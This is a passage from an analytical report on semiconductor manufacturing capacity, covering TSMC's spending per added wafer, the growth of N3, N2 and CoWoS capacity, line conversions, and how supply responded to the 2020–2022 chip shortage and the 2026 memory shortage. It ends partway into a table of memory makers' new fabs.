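TSMC's rival GlobalFoundries, which had funding from Abu Dhabi, had an even bolder plan. It wanted to double its 300 mm capacity within two years and triple it within four, which would have meant growth of 41% a year for two years, or 32% a year for four.

### The surge of 2020–2022

TSMC's spending doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $17.2 billion to $36.3 billion. In 2021 the company said it expected to invest $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion. Over those three years, capacity rose from 13.0 million to 16.1 million wafers, or 7.3% a year. TSMC attributed most of the increase to its newest processes, which were 5 nm and 7 nm in 2020 and 3 nm and 5 nm in 2023.

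These single-digit growth rates still meant large additions. In 2022, TSMC added about 1.25 million wafers of yearly capacity, more than the 1.0 million it had planned to add in 2011. The 2022 addition was 9% growth, while the 2011 plan was for 20%, because TSMC's capacity had nearly tripled in between.

Demand fell just as the new capacity arrived. TSMC shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021 and 15.3 million in 2022, slightly more than its stated capacity in both years. It expected to ship 14–15 million in 2023 but shipped 12.0 million, followed by 12.9 million in 2024, according to its annual report for 2024. Shipments in those two years were only about three quarters of capacity. TSMC cut spending by 16% in 2023 and held it almost flat in 2024, so the surge in spending lasted two years.

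When AI demand rose sharply, TSMC used that slack to raise its shipments in 2025 with hardly any new capacity. By the second quarter of 2026, utilisation had reached 96.6%, according to S&P Global, leaving little slack.

### The surge of 2025–2026

The current surge is the largest in dollars. TSMC began 2026 with a spending budget of $52–56 billion for the year and raised it to $60–64 billion in July. Management tied the increase to long-term customer commitments, according to Van Gerven's *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (2026). Morningstar describes it as a response to the largest cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

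TSMC's capital spending is still accelerating within 2026. w.media's *TSMC raises 2026 capital budget to US$ 64 billion* reports spending of $15.5 billion in the second quarter, 41% more than in the first. First-half spending was therefore about $26.5 billion, which leaves $33–38 billion for the second half. A full year at the second-half rate would cost $67–75 billion.

TSMC says it is too early to give a figure for 2027, so there are only analysts' forecasts. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the October results call, reports an average forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These are 21%, 37% and 45% above the middle of the 2026 range. TSMC would therefore meet the average forecast by spending only slightly faster than the pace it has to reach by the end of this year.

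TSMC could afford to spend more on capacity. Its capital spending was 53% of revenue in 2021 and 48% in 2022, but only 33% in 2025. If sales grow by 44% in 2026, this year's budget will be about 35% of revenue. At the 2021 share, it would be about $93 billion, so something other than money must be limiting TSMC's spending. Plausible candidates are construction time, equipment supply and caution after the 2023 downturn.

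TSMC has also been building faster, with nine fab phases a year built or converted in 2025 and 2026, up from an earlier average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A phase is one section of a large fab, with its own clean room. 张 reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. Over the next few years, it plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

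None of this raises total capacity in 2026, when TSMC planned zero growth. TSMC made that plan before it increased its budget in July, but money approved in July could hardly add capacity by December. Over 2025 and 2026 together, TSMC will have spent about $103 billion while its annual capacity rises by half a million wafers.

### Spending per added wafer

Dividing spending by the capacity added gives a rough price for the ability to make one more wafer every year. It is not the cost of a single wafer, since a line runs for many years. From 2021 to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion:

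$$\frac{\$167\ \text{billion}}{17.5\ \text{million} - 13.0\ \text{million}} \approx \$37{,}000$$

| Period | Spending ($ billion) | Capacity added (million wafers a year, 300 mm equivalents) | Spending per added wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 (2011 planned) | 13.7 | 1.6 | $8,600 |
| 2019–2020 | 32.1 | 1.0 | $32,000 |
| 2021–2022 | 66.3 | 2.2 | $31,000 |
| 2023–2024 | 60.2 | 1.8 | $33,000 |
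| 2025 | 40.9 | 0.5 | $82,000 |

An added wafer cost 4.4 times as much in 2021–2025 as in 2010–2011. The ratio is 3.8 if the earlier cost is based only on the achieved figures for 2010, which give $9,900 per added wafer. American consumer prices rose by a little over a third between the two periods, so general inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

The price TSMC paid for each unit of added capacity hardly changed from 2019 to 2024. TSMC doubled its spending from 2019–2020 to 2021–2022 and roughly doubled the wafer capacity it added, so capacity growth rose from 4% a year to 8%. In 2021, spending grew 74% and capacity only 7%, mostly because TSMC's existing capacity was already large, not because the price rose. Most of the rise in price came between 2011 and 2019, as TSMC moved from 28 nm-class processes to 7 nm and below.

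The jump to $82,000 in 2025 is probably exaggerated by timing, because TSMC was paying that year for many fabs that will only add capacity in later years. Matching each year's added capacity with the previous year's spending lowers the 2021–2025 average from $37,000 to $32,000, and a two-year lag lowers it to $29,000. Both are still more than three times the figure for 2010–2011, which a lag would probably lower too.

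### Why a dollar buys fewer wafers

The cost of new capacity depends heavily on the process, as two sites where TSMC was building in 2022 show. The Kumamoto fab in Japan, for processes between 12 and 28 nm, was to cost $8.6 billion and make 55,000 wafers a month. The first two Arizona fabs, for 4 nm and 3 nm, were to cost about $40 billion and make over 600,000 wafers a year. That is $13,000 per wafer of yearly capacity in Kumamoto and up to $67,000 in Arizona. Both sites are outside Taiwan and have nearly the same planned output, so most of the fivefold difference must come from the process, although construction costs in Arizona and Japan also differ.

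Newer processes cost more because they need more expensive machines and each wafer passes through the machines more times. These two effects multiply: if a new process needs 25% more passes, the same machines can handle only 80% as many wafers, so a company has to buy 25% more machines, at higher prices, to keep its wafer count.

Building abroad is a secondary cause of the rise in the price TSMC pays per added wafer of capacity. TSMC acknowledges that its overseas fabs cost more, though it says it can absorb the difference. Its planned investment in Arizona has grown to $265 billion, according to Morningstar. But the price per added wafer had already reached $32,000 by 2019–2020, before the Arizona and Kumamoto projects could affect it much, and TSMC plans more than twice as many new plants in Taiwan as abroad.

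TSMC also spends money long before the new capacity produces wafers. It had started building the second Arizona fab by December 2022 and planned to begin production there in 2026. It now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after construction began. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Board approval comes even earlier than the spending. *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports the board's August decision, and the company pays out such sums over the following months and years.

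TSMC spends 10–20% of its budget on advanced packaging, testing and mask-making (masks carry the patterns that machines print onto wafers), none of which adds wafer capacity. In 2026 that is $6–13 billion, more than its entire budget in 2010. The published totals also include equipment for research.

TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which uses money and construction crews without raising total capacity. The conversion is fairly cheap because 3 nm production can reuse 85–90% of the tools. The count of nine phases a year includes such conversions, so it overstates how much new space the company is adding.

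Closures of old lines are unlikely to explain much of TSMC's slow capacity growth up to 2025, but they could explain part of the zero growth in 2026. TSMC had one 150 mm fab and six 200 mm fabs in early 2020 and still lists the same number for 2025. It may have removed equipment inside them, but it closed no whole fab on balance. In February 2026, it announced plans to shrink or close 200 mm lines.

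A rough calculation indicates how much the cost of new lines limits growth. Suppose TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced processes at Arizona's cost per wafer and 10% to specialty processes at Kumamoto's. If that spending immediately produced finished lines, TSMC would add 1.1–1.2 million wafers of yearly capacity, or about 7%. The high cost of new lines alone would therefore hold growth to single digits, even with a record budget. Delays, conversions and closures would have to account for the gap between 7% and zero. The unit costs are four years old and come from announcements, so the true figure could well be below 7%, though Taiwanese fabs may be cheaper than Arizona's.

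The same costs make the growth of 2010–2011 very hard to repeat. To raise its capacity by 20% in a year, TSMC would now have to add 3.5 million wafers of annual output. At Arizona's cost per wafer, that would take about $233 billion, nearly four times the 2026 budget. At Kumamoto's cost, it would take $46 billion, which TSMC could easily afford, but the new lines would make chips that few AI data centres need.

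### What the money buys instead

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, down from 15.3 million in 2022, after spending another $101 billion. Its revenue grew by 61% over the same three years, from $75.9 billion to $122.4 billion. Revenue per wafer shipped rose from about $5,000 to about $8,200.

TSMC's wafer mix shifted toward processes at 7 nm and below, which brought in 53% of wafer revenue in 2022 and 74% in 2025. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both years, revenue from these processes grew about 2.3-fold, while revenue from older ones fell by about a tenth. Some of the increase came from higher prices, and about 15% of revenue in 2025 came from packaging, testing and other work, so the rise in revenue per wafer overstates how much more each wafer can do.

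Customers get more from a wafer made on a newer process. TSMC said in 2022 that its 2 nm chips would run 10–15% faster than 3 nm ones at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. Wafer counts don't measure these gains or the extra value of advanced packaging.

TSMC's spending growth is a poor proxy for growth in its wafer capacity. Spending grew faster than capacity in 2021 and 2025, and in 2023 it fell by 16% while capacity grew by 6%. For AI chips, total capacity can also be misleading, because TSMC can multiply its output on a new process while the total stays flat.

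## Growth of single processes and products

TSMC's capacity for 3 nm chips roughly tripled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, and its capacity for CoWoS packaging rose about ninefold, while its total wafer capacity rose by only 9%. A new process or product can grow this fast because it starts small and companies convert existing lines to it. Packaging lines also need less equipment per wafer than fabs do. The highest rates last only a few years, because the base soon grows and fewer lines remain to convert.

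### TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes

TSMC calls these processes N3 and N2. It doesn't publish capacity for each one, so the monthly figures below are estimates, mostly from its suppliers. The figures for the end of 2026 are forecasts that analysts and newspapers made earlier that year.

| Process | End of 2023 (wafers a month) | End of 2025 | End of 2026, forecast | Mid-2027, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
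| N3 | about 60,000 | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| N2 | – | 30,000–40,000 | 90,000–100,000 | 110,000 |

The starting figure for N3 comes from reports cited by Tom's Hardware, and the next two from TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026). These figures imply growth of 44% a year for three years. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) uses an expert interview to put N3 capacity above 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. That would move some of the growth from 2026 to earlier years but hardly change the three-year rate. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for N3 because demand was so strong.

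TSMC's own figure is lower, at about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. The Tribune applies it to N3 alone, but *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) and Tom's Hardware both give it as the rate for N3 and the older 5 nm process, N5, combined. The combined reading fits the estimates much better, because at 25% a year N3 alone would have grown from 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to only 117,000 by the end of 2026.

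N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. If the estimates are right, its capacity grew about 2.7-fold in 2026. The Taipei Times reported that TSMC expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's in 2023.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much of this capacity had produced finished wafers by the autumn. N2 brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third, according to 张. TSMC's total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, so N2 revenue roughly tripled. If wafers brought in 85% of total revenue, as they did in 2025, third-quarter N2 revenue was about $3.2 billion. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) gives a price of up to $30,000 per wafer. At that price, TSMC would have sold about 35,000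 N2 wafers a month, and at $25,000 about 42,000.

Wafers sold in the summer entered the fab months earlier, so these sales are consistent with capacity of 30,000–40,000 wafers a month at the start of the year, followed by some growth. They don't confirm the forecast of 90,000–100,000 a month by the end of the year, because most of that capacity had not yet produced any revenue.

The best-known N2 figure, growth of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, is a plan. A TSMC vice president repeated the annual rate in May, according to Focus Taiwan, although Nenni's wording could mean 70% in total, which would be only 30% a year. TSMC's statement in October that yearly capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027 also supports the annual rate. Two years at 70% would multiply capacity by 2.9. If capacity doubles in 2027, growth of 45% in 2028 would meet the plan, so either growth will slow sharply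 in 2028 or TSMC has raised its plans since the spring.

Doubling yearly capacity also takes less building than it seems to, because the total for 2026 includes months when few N2 tools were in place. Suppose capacity rises steadily from 35,000 to 90,000 wafers a month during 2026, then reaches 110,000 by mid-2027 and 130,000 by the end of that year. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports the mid-2027 figure. In this example, year-end capacity rises by 44% in 2027, but average capacity rises by 76%, from 62,500 to 110,000 wafers a month. To more than double the average, TSMC would have to build faster than this in late 2027, unless N2 capacity arrived later in 2026 than the example assumes.

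### CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory

CoWoS capacity has grown faster than N3 capacity. The table uses the midpoint wherever a source gives a range or two sources differ.

| Year-end | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Added during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 23,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 72,500 | 35,000 | 93% |
| 2026, forecast | 130,000 | 57,500 | 79% |
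| 2027, forecast | 200,000 | 70,000 | 54% |
| 2028, plan | 260,000 | 60,000 | 30% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The 2025 figure lies between the 65,000–75,000 he forecast in 2024 and the 80,000 that TrendForce (2024) reported. TrendForce (2026) gives 120,000–140,000 for 2026. The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The 2028 figure appears in both 정's article and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

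From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, capacity grew by 108% a year. TSMC's own figure of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027 includes slower years at both ends. It implies a 19-fold increase, so if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it was about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the estimates for 2023.

The yearly additions triple between 2024 and 2027, but the growth rate falls by two thirds. To double capacity again in 2027, TSMC would have to add 130,000 wafers per month of capacity, more than it added in the previous three years combined.

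Forecasters repeatedly underestimated this growth. In 2023, TrendForce expected advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30–40% in 2024, according to TechPowerUp. In 2024, AnandTech reported, TSMC planned to expand capacity by just over 60% a year through 2026, to a little more than four times the 2023 level. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. Early forecasts for N2 and N3 capacity at the end of 2026 were also too low, at 60,000 and 150,000 wafers a month. A published plan for one product is therefore a poor upper bound on its capacity while demand for it is still rising. Forecasts for products that disappointed were presumably too high.

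Growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, is harder to measure because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron don't publish wafer counts for it. Growth in CoWoS capacity gives an indirect estimate, since most AI processors packaged with CoWoS use HBM. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package with 20 HBM stacks and a package of more than 40 reticles with 64 stacks, according to TrendForce. Both have about 1.5 stacks per reticle, so the number of stacks per CoWoS wafer may not change much as packages grow.

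If that ratio also held for earlier packages, the number of HBM stacks grew about as fast as CoWoS capacity, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2026. DRAM wafer use for HBM would have grown faster if the stacks became taller, and more slowly if yields improved. This estimate is inferred from packaging capacity rather than measured at memory fabs, and it could be off by tens of percentage points a year.

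### Faster growth in earlier decades

Similar rates have occurred before. Shipments of new DRAM generations grew even faster in 1983 and 1984, but those figures are counts of chips rather than wafer capacity, so the expansion of 300 mm lines in the 2000s is a better comparison. In the year to early 2008, chipmakers raised 300 mm capacity by 57%, from about 1.04 million wafers a month to 1.63 million. The world's capacity for all chips at 7 nm and below was 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, and SEMI expected it to grow by 18% in 2026. 300 mm capacity therefore grew about three times as fast from a similar base. It helped that almost any kind of chip could move to 300 mm wafers, while only some chips justify the cost of a 7 nm process. The wafers made in the 2000s were also much simpler to make than 7 nm wafers.

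N2 stands out for its first-year capacity. If it reaches 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, that will be more than twice the roughly 40,000 that Tom's Hardware gives for Intel's Fab 52, a leading-edge fab, when fully equipped.

### The arithmetic of a small base

A new line's output can more than double in a year while barely changing a company's total capacity. TSMC expects output at its first Arizona fab to rise by 80% in 2026 and at its first Kumamoto fab by 130%, according to The Tribune, while its total capacity stays flat. TSMC also plans to expand capacity for SoIC, a newer technique that stacks chips directly on top of one another, by more than 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, faster than for CoWoS but from a smaller base.

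Grouping several processes gives a much lower rate. In June 2025, SEMI forecast that capacity for all chips at 7 nm and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year, twice the rate for all 300 mm capacity. SEMI forecast that capacity at 2 nm and below would rise from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028, or at least 36% a year.

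Growth also slows in SEMI's yearly figures. Capacity at 7 nm and below grows by 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, then by about 10% a year to 2028.

In the following example, a new process grows by 70% a year while total capacity grows by 7%. Total capacity starts at 1,000 units, including 50 for the new process.

| Year | New process | All other capacity | Total | Share of the new process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
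| 0 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 85 | 985 | 1,070 | 8% |
| 2 | 145 | 1,000 | 1,145 | 13% |
| 3 | 246 | 979 | 1,225 | 20% |
| 4 | 418 | 893 | 1,311 | 32% |
| 5 | 710 | 693 | 1,403 | 51% |

In the first year, the new process takes 35 of the 70 added units, and everything else can still grow by 3.7%. In the third year it needs 101 units but the total rises by only 80, so other capacity has to shrink. The limit is the same as for China's share of world capacity: the new process uses up all the growth once its share of the total reaches

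$$s = \frac{g_{\text{total}}}{g_{\text{process}}} = \frac{7\%}{70\%} = 10\%$$

Beyond that share, the process can keep growing at the same rate only if companies convert other lines to it or total capacity grows faster. In the example, it would account for all of the industry's capacity in about six and a half years.

At 95,000 wafers a month, TSMC's N2 process would have about 6.5% of the company's capacity at the end of 2026. If N2 then grew by 70% a year and total capacity by 7%, N2's share would pass 10% by the end of 2027. Another 70% increase in 2028 would require more capacity than TSMC added that year, so the company would have to shrink its other processes.

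The same conflict appears in SEMI's forecast. Two years of 70% growth would add about 180,000 wafers a month of N2 capacity by the end of 2028, three quarters of the 240,000 that SEMI expected the whole industry to add at 7 nm and below. Global Semi Research expects N3 to exceed 300,000 wafers a month if three further fab phases open in 2028, which would add another 120,000. N2 and N3 together would then add more capacity than SEMI expected from all processes at 7 nm and below. SEMI's forecast is probably too low because it predates TSMC's increase in planned spending, but converting 5 nm and 7 nm lines would also reduce the conflict.

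### Conversion of existing lines

Converting existing fabs lets a process keep growing when there is little new floor space. TSMC's Fab 15B in central Taiwan made chips at 5 nm, 6 nm and 7 nm, and according to Global Semi Research it ran at about 70% of capacity for a long time. TSMC is installing N3 equipment in part of the building and aims to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year, using the existing clean room and workforce.

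A new phase of the same size takes longer. Global Semi Research expects TSMC to start installing equipment in the next phase of Fab 18B, its main N3 site, in early 2027. Production would begin in mid-2027 at the earliest and reach 25,000 wafers a month a year later, about a year and a half after the first tools arrive, not counting construction. Three further phases may have to wait until 2028, partly because staff are scarce.

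Fab 15B had spare capacity when it was running at 70%, but it has been full since the end of 2025. Further conversion there will therefore reduce TSMC's output on older processes, and demand for 6 nm and 7 nm chips has recently risen.

TSMC's revenue may already reflect the conversion of N5 tools to N3. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33% and N5's fell from 33% to 28%. In dollars, N3 revenue grew by about 28% and N5 revenue was flat, while total revenue rose by 16%. This is what one would expect if TSMC was moving some N5 equipment to N3, but prices and customers' orders also affect revenue, so these figures don't show how many tools it moved.

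Samsung planned even faster growth for 1c, its newest DRAM process. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025) describes a plan to raise capacity from 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 200,000 by the end of 2026, an increase of 233%. Samsung would convert existing DRAM lines and also install new ones at its P4 fab in Pyeongtaek.

Samsung's total DRAM output was 650,000–700,000 wafers a month. Even if all the added 1c capacity were new, the total would rise by only 20–22%, and by less if any of it came from converted lines. Samsung added 130,000 wafers a month in the boom of 2022. The 1c figures are targets for having equipment ready, so finished chips would follow months later. SK Hynix planned a similar switch, with more than half of its ordinary DRAM output in Korea on 1c by the end of 2026.

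Converting a line to a new process raises bit output even if it adds no wafers, but only once per generation. To grow further, a company that has converted all its lines has to build new ones or wait for the next process.

### Why packaging lines are quicker to add

A CoWoS line joins finished dies with wiring much coarser than the circuits inside a processor. It needs far fewer layers and can use older, cheaper lithography machines, so each wafer of capacity costs less.

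TSMC's 2026 budget gives an upper limit on that cost. It includes $6–13 billion for packaging, testing and mask-making. CoWoS capacity grew by about 57,500 wafers a month during the year, or 690,000 wafers a year. If all the money had gone into CoWoS, TSMC would have paid $9,000–19,000 per added wafer of yearly capacity, compared with up to $67,000 at its first two Arizona fabs. The actual cost is probably lower, since some of the money went to other work and some will pay for the larger CoWoS additions of 2027.

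Packaging plants can also occupy buildings designed for other uses. TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux and converted it into a packaging plant, AP8. TrendForce reported in December 2024 that small-scale production would start there by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware expected the plant to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, nearly three times TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023.

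Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools, and in July 2026 suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders for the next expansion. If a building is available, packaging capacity can therefore grow within about a year of a surge in demand, while a new fab takes several years.

Growth in CoWoS wafers can overstate growth in the number of AI processors, because the packages are getting larger. The largest package TSMC now makes in volume covers 5.5 reticles, and the version planned for 2028 covers 14, about 2.5 times the area. If CoWoS capacity doubles between 2026 and 2028 and every customer moves from the 5.5-reticle package to the 14-reticle one, TSMC will make about a fifth fewer packages, though each will hold much more silicon.

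## How supply responded to the shortages of 2020–2022 and 2026

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 and the memory shortage of 2026 test how fast the industry can grow, because buyers would pay for more chips than they could get and growth depended mainly on what producers could or would build. Capacity still grew slowly. It rose by about 8.5% in 2021, and SEMI expects 300 mm memory capacity to rise by only about 2% in 2027, even though the price of a standard DRAM chip rose 5.5-fold in the eleven months to September 2026. In both shortages, more than half of the early growth in output came from existing fabs.

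### The first response, in 2021

The first shortage began in 2020. People working and studying at home bought more computers, and carmakers that had cancelled chip orders that spring found that other customers had taken the capacity when they tried to reorder. Wafer starts grew by 19.0% in 2021, more than twice as fast as capacity, because utilisation rose to 93.8%. For 2022, IC Insights expected capacity to grow by 8.7% and utilisation to fall to 93.0%, implying growth of only about 8% in wafer starts.

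Most of the capacity growth in 2021 probably wasn't a response to the shortages, although Knometa, whose own figure for that growth is 8.6%, called it one in an article that SEMI published. In 2019, before the pandemic, IC Insights had forecast that the industry would add capacity for 20.8 million wafers a year in 2021. World capacity was about 21 million wafers a month at the end of 2020, so growth of 8.5% came to roughly 21 million wafers a year, about as much as IC Insights had forecast. The shortage may still have mattered, since memory makers had postponed expansions in 2019 and might have done so again if demand had been weak.

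The opening dates of new fabs support this reading. Fourteen 300 mm fabs opened in 2021, as many as in 2005 and more than in any year between, according to Knometa figures published by SEMI (2022). IC Insights' figures imply 13. Given how long a fab takes to build, companies must have started most of these in 2018 or 2019. The table compares Knometa's schedule from early 2022 with its figures from a year later, published in SEMI's *Despite market weakness, new 300mm fabs still opening in 2023* (2023).

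| Year of opening | New 300 mm fabs, early 2022 report | New 300 mm fabs, 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 (counted) | – |
| 2022 | 10 (scheduled) | 14 (from year-end totals) |
| 2023 | 13 (scheduled) | 13 (opening) |
| 2024 | 10 (scheduled) | 15 (scheduled) |
| 2025 | – | 17 (scheduled) |

The number of fabs scheduled to open in 2024 rose from 10 to 15 within a year, and the 17 scheduled for 2025 would have been a record. Companies could have decided to build these fabs during the shortage, but the fabs were due to open after it had ended. The rise from 10 to 14 for 2022 is harder to interpret because no company can build a fab in under a year. Some projects must have finished early, or Knometa must have added fabs it had missed.

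Chipmakers raised their spending much sooner than they added capacity. The industry's capital spending reached 25% of its sales in 2021, and TSMC spent 74% more than in 2020. Texas Instruments raised its spending by 279%, mostly to equip a second fab in Richardson, Texas, that would more than double its wafer capacity there. Knometa noted that when spending had been this high relative to sales, companies had usually been adding too much capacity, and a correction had followed.

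Capacity for 200 mm wafers, an older size, grew more slowly. SEMI (2022) forecast in October 2022 that it would rise by 20% from 2021 to 2025, or 4.7% a year, with 13 new lines. Over those four years, SEMI expected 200 mm capacity to rise by 58% for automotive and power chips and by 66% in China, but by only 2% in Korea. Carmakers were among the buyers hit hardest by the shortage, and many of the parts they lacked came from 200 mm lines. But companies that needed more capacity for power chips had begun to build 300 mm fabs for them. Five of the 13 fabs opening in 2023 were mainly for products other than integrated circuits.

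Governments also offered subsidies, but these came too late and did almost nothing for output in 2021 or 2022. The United States passed its CHIPS Act, which subsidizes domestic fabs, in August 2022. Micron signed its final agreement under the act in December 2024 and expects the first wafers from its first new Idaho fab in mid-2027, nearly five years after the act passed. Subsidies may well raise capacity in the late 2020s, or move it from one country to another.

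### The downturn of 2023

In early 2022, Knometa forecast that capacity would grow by 8.7% that year and 8.2% in 2023. The 2022 forecast was probably about right. SEMI (2023) described the growth of 300 mm capacity in 2022 as strong, there were more new 300 mm fabs than Knometa had expected, and TSMC's capacity grew by 9%. The 2023 forecast was too high. SEMI later estimated that capacity excluding discrete devices grew by only about 4.8% that year. On a base of about 24 million wafers a month, the shortfall was roughly 0.8 million wafers a month, or the capacity of nine large 300 mm fabs. The forecast and the estimate come from different firms' series, but the gap of more than three percentage points is too large for that alone to explain.

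Demand had collapsed much sooner than forecasters expected. Knometa had thought new capacity might push prices down in 2024, and IC Insights had predicted good growth in chip sales volumes for 2022 and 2023. Instead, TSMC's shipments fell by about a fifth in 2023. Memory makers suffered more and opened no new 300 mm fabs that year.

In July 2023, the 13 fabs that Knometa had scheduled for that year were still opening, even though total capacity grew far less than Knometa had forecast. A company saves little by halting a nearly finished building, but it can save a lot by ordering fewer tools for it. Most of the slowdown must therefore have come from companies equipping their fabs more slowly or closing old lines.

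The slump had a more lasting effect on memory than on the rest of the industry. In March 2023, SEMI forecast that from 2022 to 2026, 300 mm capacity would grow by 12% a year at foundries, by 30% a year for analog and power chips, and by only 4% a year for memory, where the next shortage occurred. SEMI expected total capacity to reach 9.6 million wafers a month in 2026. Its 2025 forecast implies almost the same total, so the industry as a whole has roughly followed the growth SEMI forecast near the bottom of the slump.

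### Prices and output in the memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres need both HBM and large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a standard DRAM part, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The same article cites estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint that world DRAM revenue in the third quarter was just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Bit shipments rose by about 4%, apparently compared with the previous quarter.

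For 2026 as a whole, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) give an estimate of growth in the industry's DRAM bits in the low twenties of percent. Combining that with the rise in revenue gives a rough price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in output for each 1% change in price. If bits rose by 22%, the average price per bit rose about 3.8-fold, and the elasticity is

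$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 1.22}{\ln (4.69/1.22)} \approx 0.15$$

Output thus rose by about 1.4% for every 10% rise in price. This overstates the response, because producers would have raised output somewhat even if prices had not changed. The two growth figures also cover slightly different periods, but no plausible correction would bring the elasticity near 1.

Buyers have kept paying. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Their total spending would rise by 50% in 2027, so their spending on memory would more than double and their other spending would fall by about a tenth. That fall seems unlikely because the same companies are ordering more AI processors, so the 68% may be too high.

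Phone and PC makers have fared worse, with shipments down about 20%. AI companies are economizing as well. Some HBM customers have moved from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, which lets them build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of SK Hynix's results call on 28 October.

Prices are still rising, though more slowly. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 3분기 영업익 180조 넘나…메모리 호황에 실적 질주* (권, 2026). *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 18 November TrendForce forecast a rise of 10–15% in the fourth quarter, then 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. The 2027 figures compound to a rise of 8–31% over the year. If TrendForce is right, supply will not overtake demand in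 2027, even at prices several times those of 2025.

Suppliers expect the shortage to last longer than that. SK Hynix told analysts that customers want more than twice what it can supply and that its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029. It said the shortage would continue until 2030. Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds modules from memory chips it buys, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply and demand will balance before late 2028 (Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

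These forecasts call for some caution. Buyers tend to order more than they need when chips are scarce, as PC makers did in 1984, so demand at twice the level of supply is partly an artefact of the shortage. Sellers also have a reason to tell investors that high prices will last. In March 1995, Dataquest expected that year's DRAM shortage to continue into 1996, but prices collapsed in 1996.

### What memory makers are building

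SEMI's *AI-driven Demand for HBM, DDR5 and Data Storage Lifts Memory Investment Outlook* (2026) puts the world's 300 mm memory capacity at 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 and 4.2 million in 2027. Because these figures are rounded, the growth could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Memory makers' spending on equipment rises by 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and by another 11% in 2027. Part of this spending goes to newer processes and taller stacks of flash cells rather than more wafers.

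If DRAM bits grew by 22% in 2026 and wafer capacity by 5%, then about 16% must have come from more bits per wafer, fuller use of the lines or sales from stock. Making HBM reduces the average number of bits per wafer, because a bit of HBM takes up more wafer area than a bit of ordinary DRAM. Micron calls the ratio of these areas the trade ratio and expects it to increase with each generation of HBM.

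New buildings will come later. The dates in the table are from Micron's remarks in March and from SemiWiki (2026), which reposted a Korea JoongAng Daily article from the same month.

| Company and site | Stage | Output |
|---|---|---|
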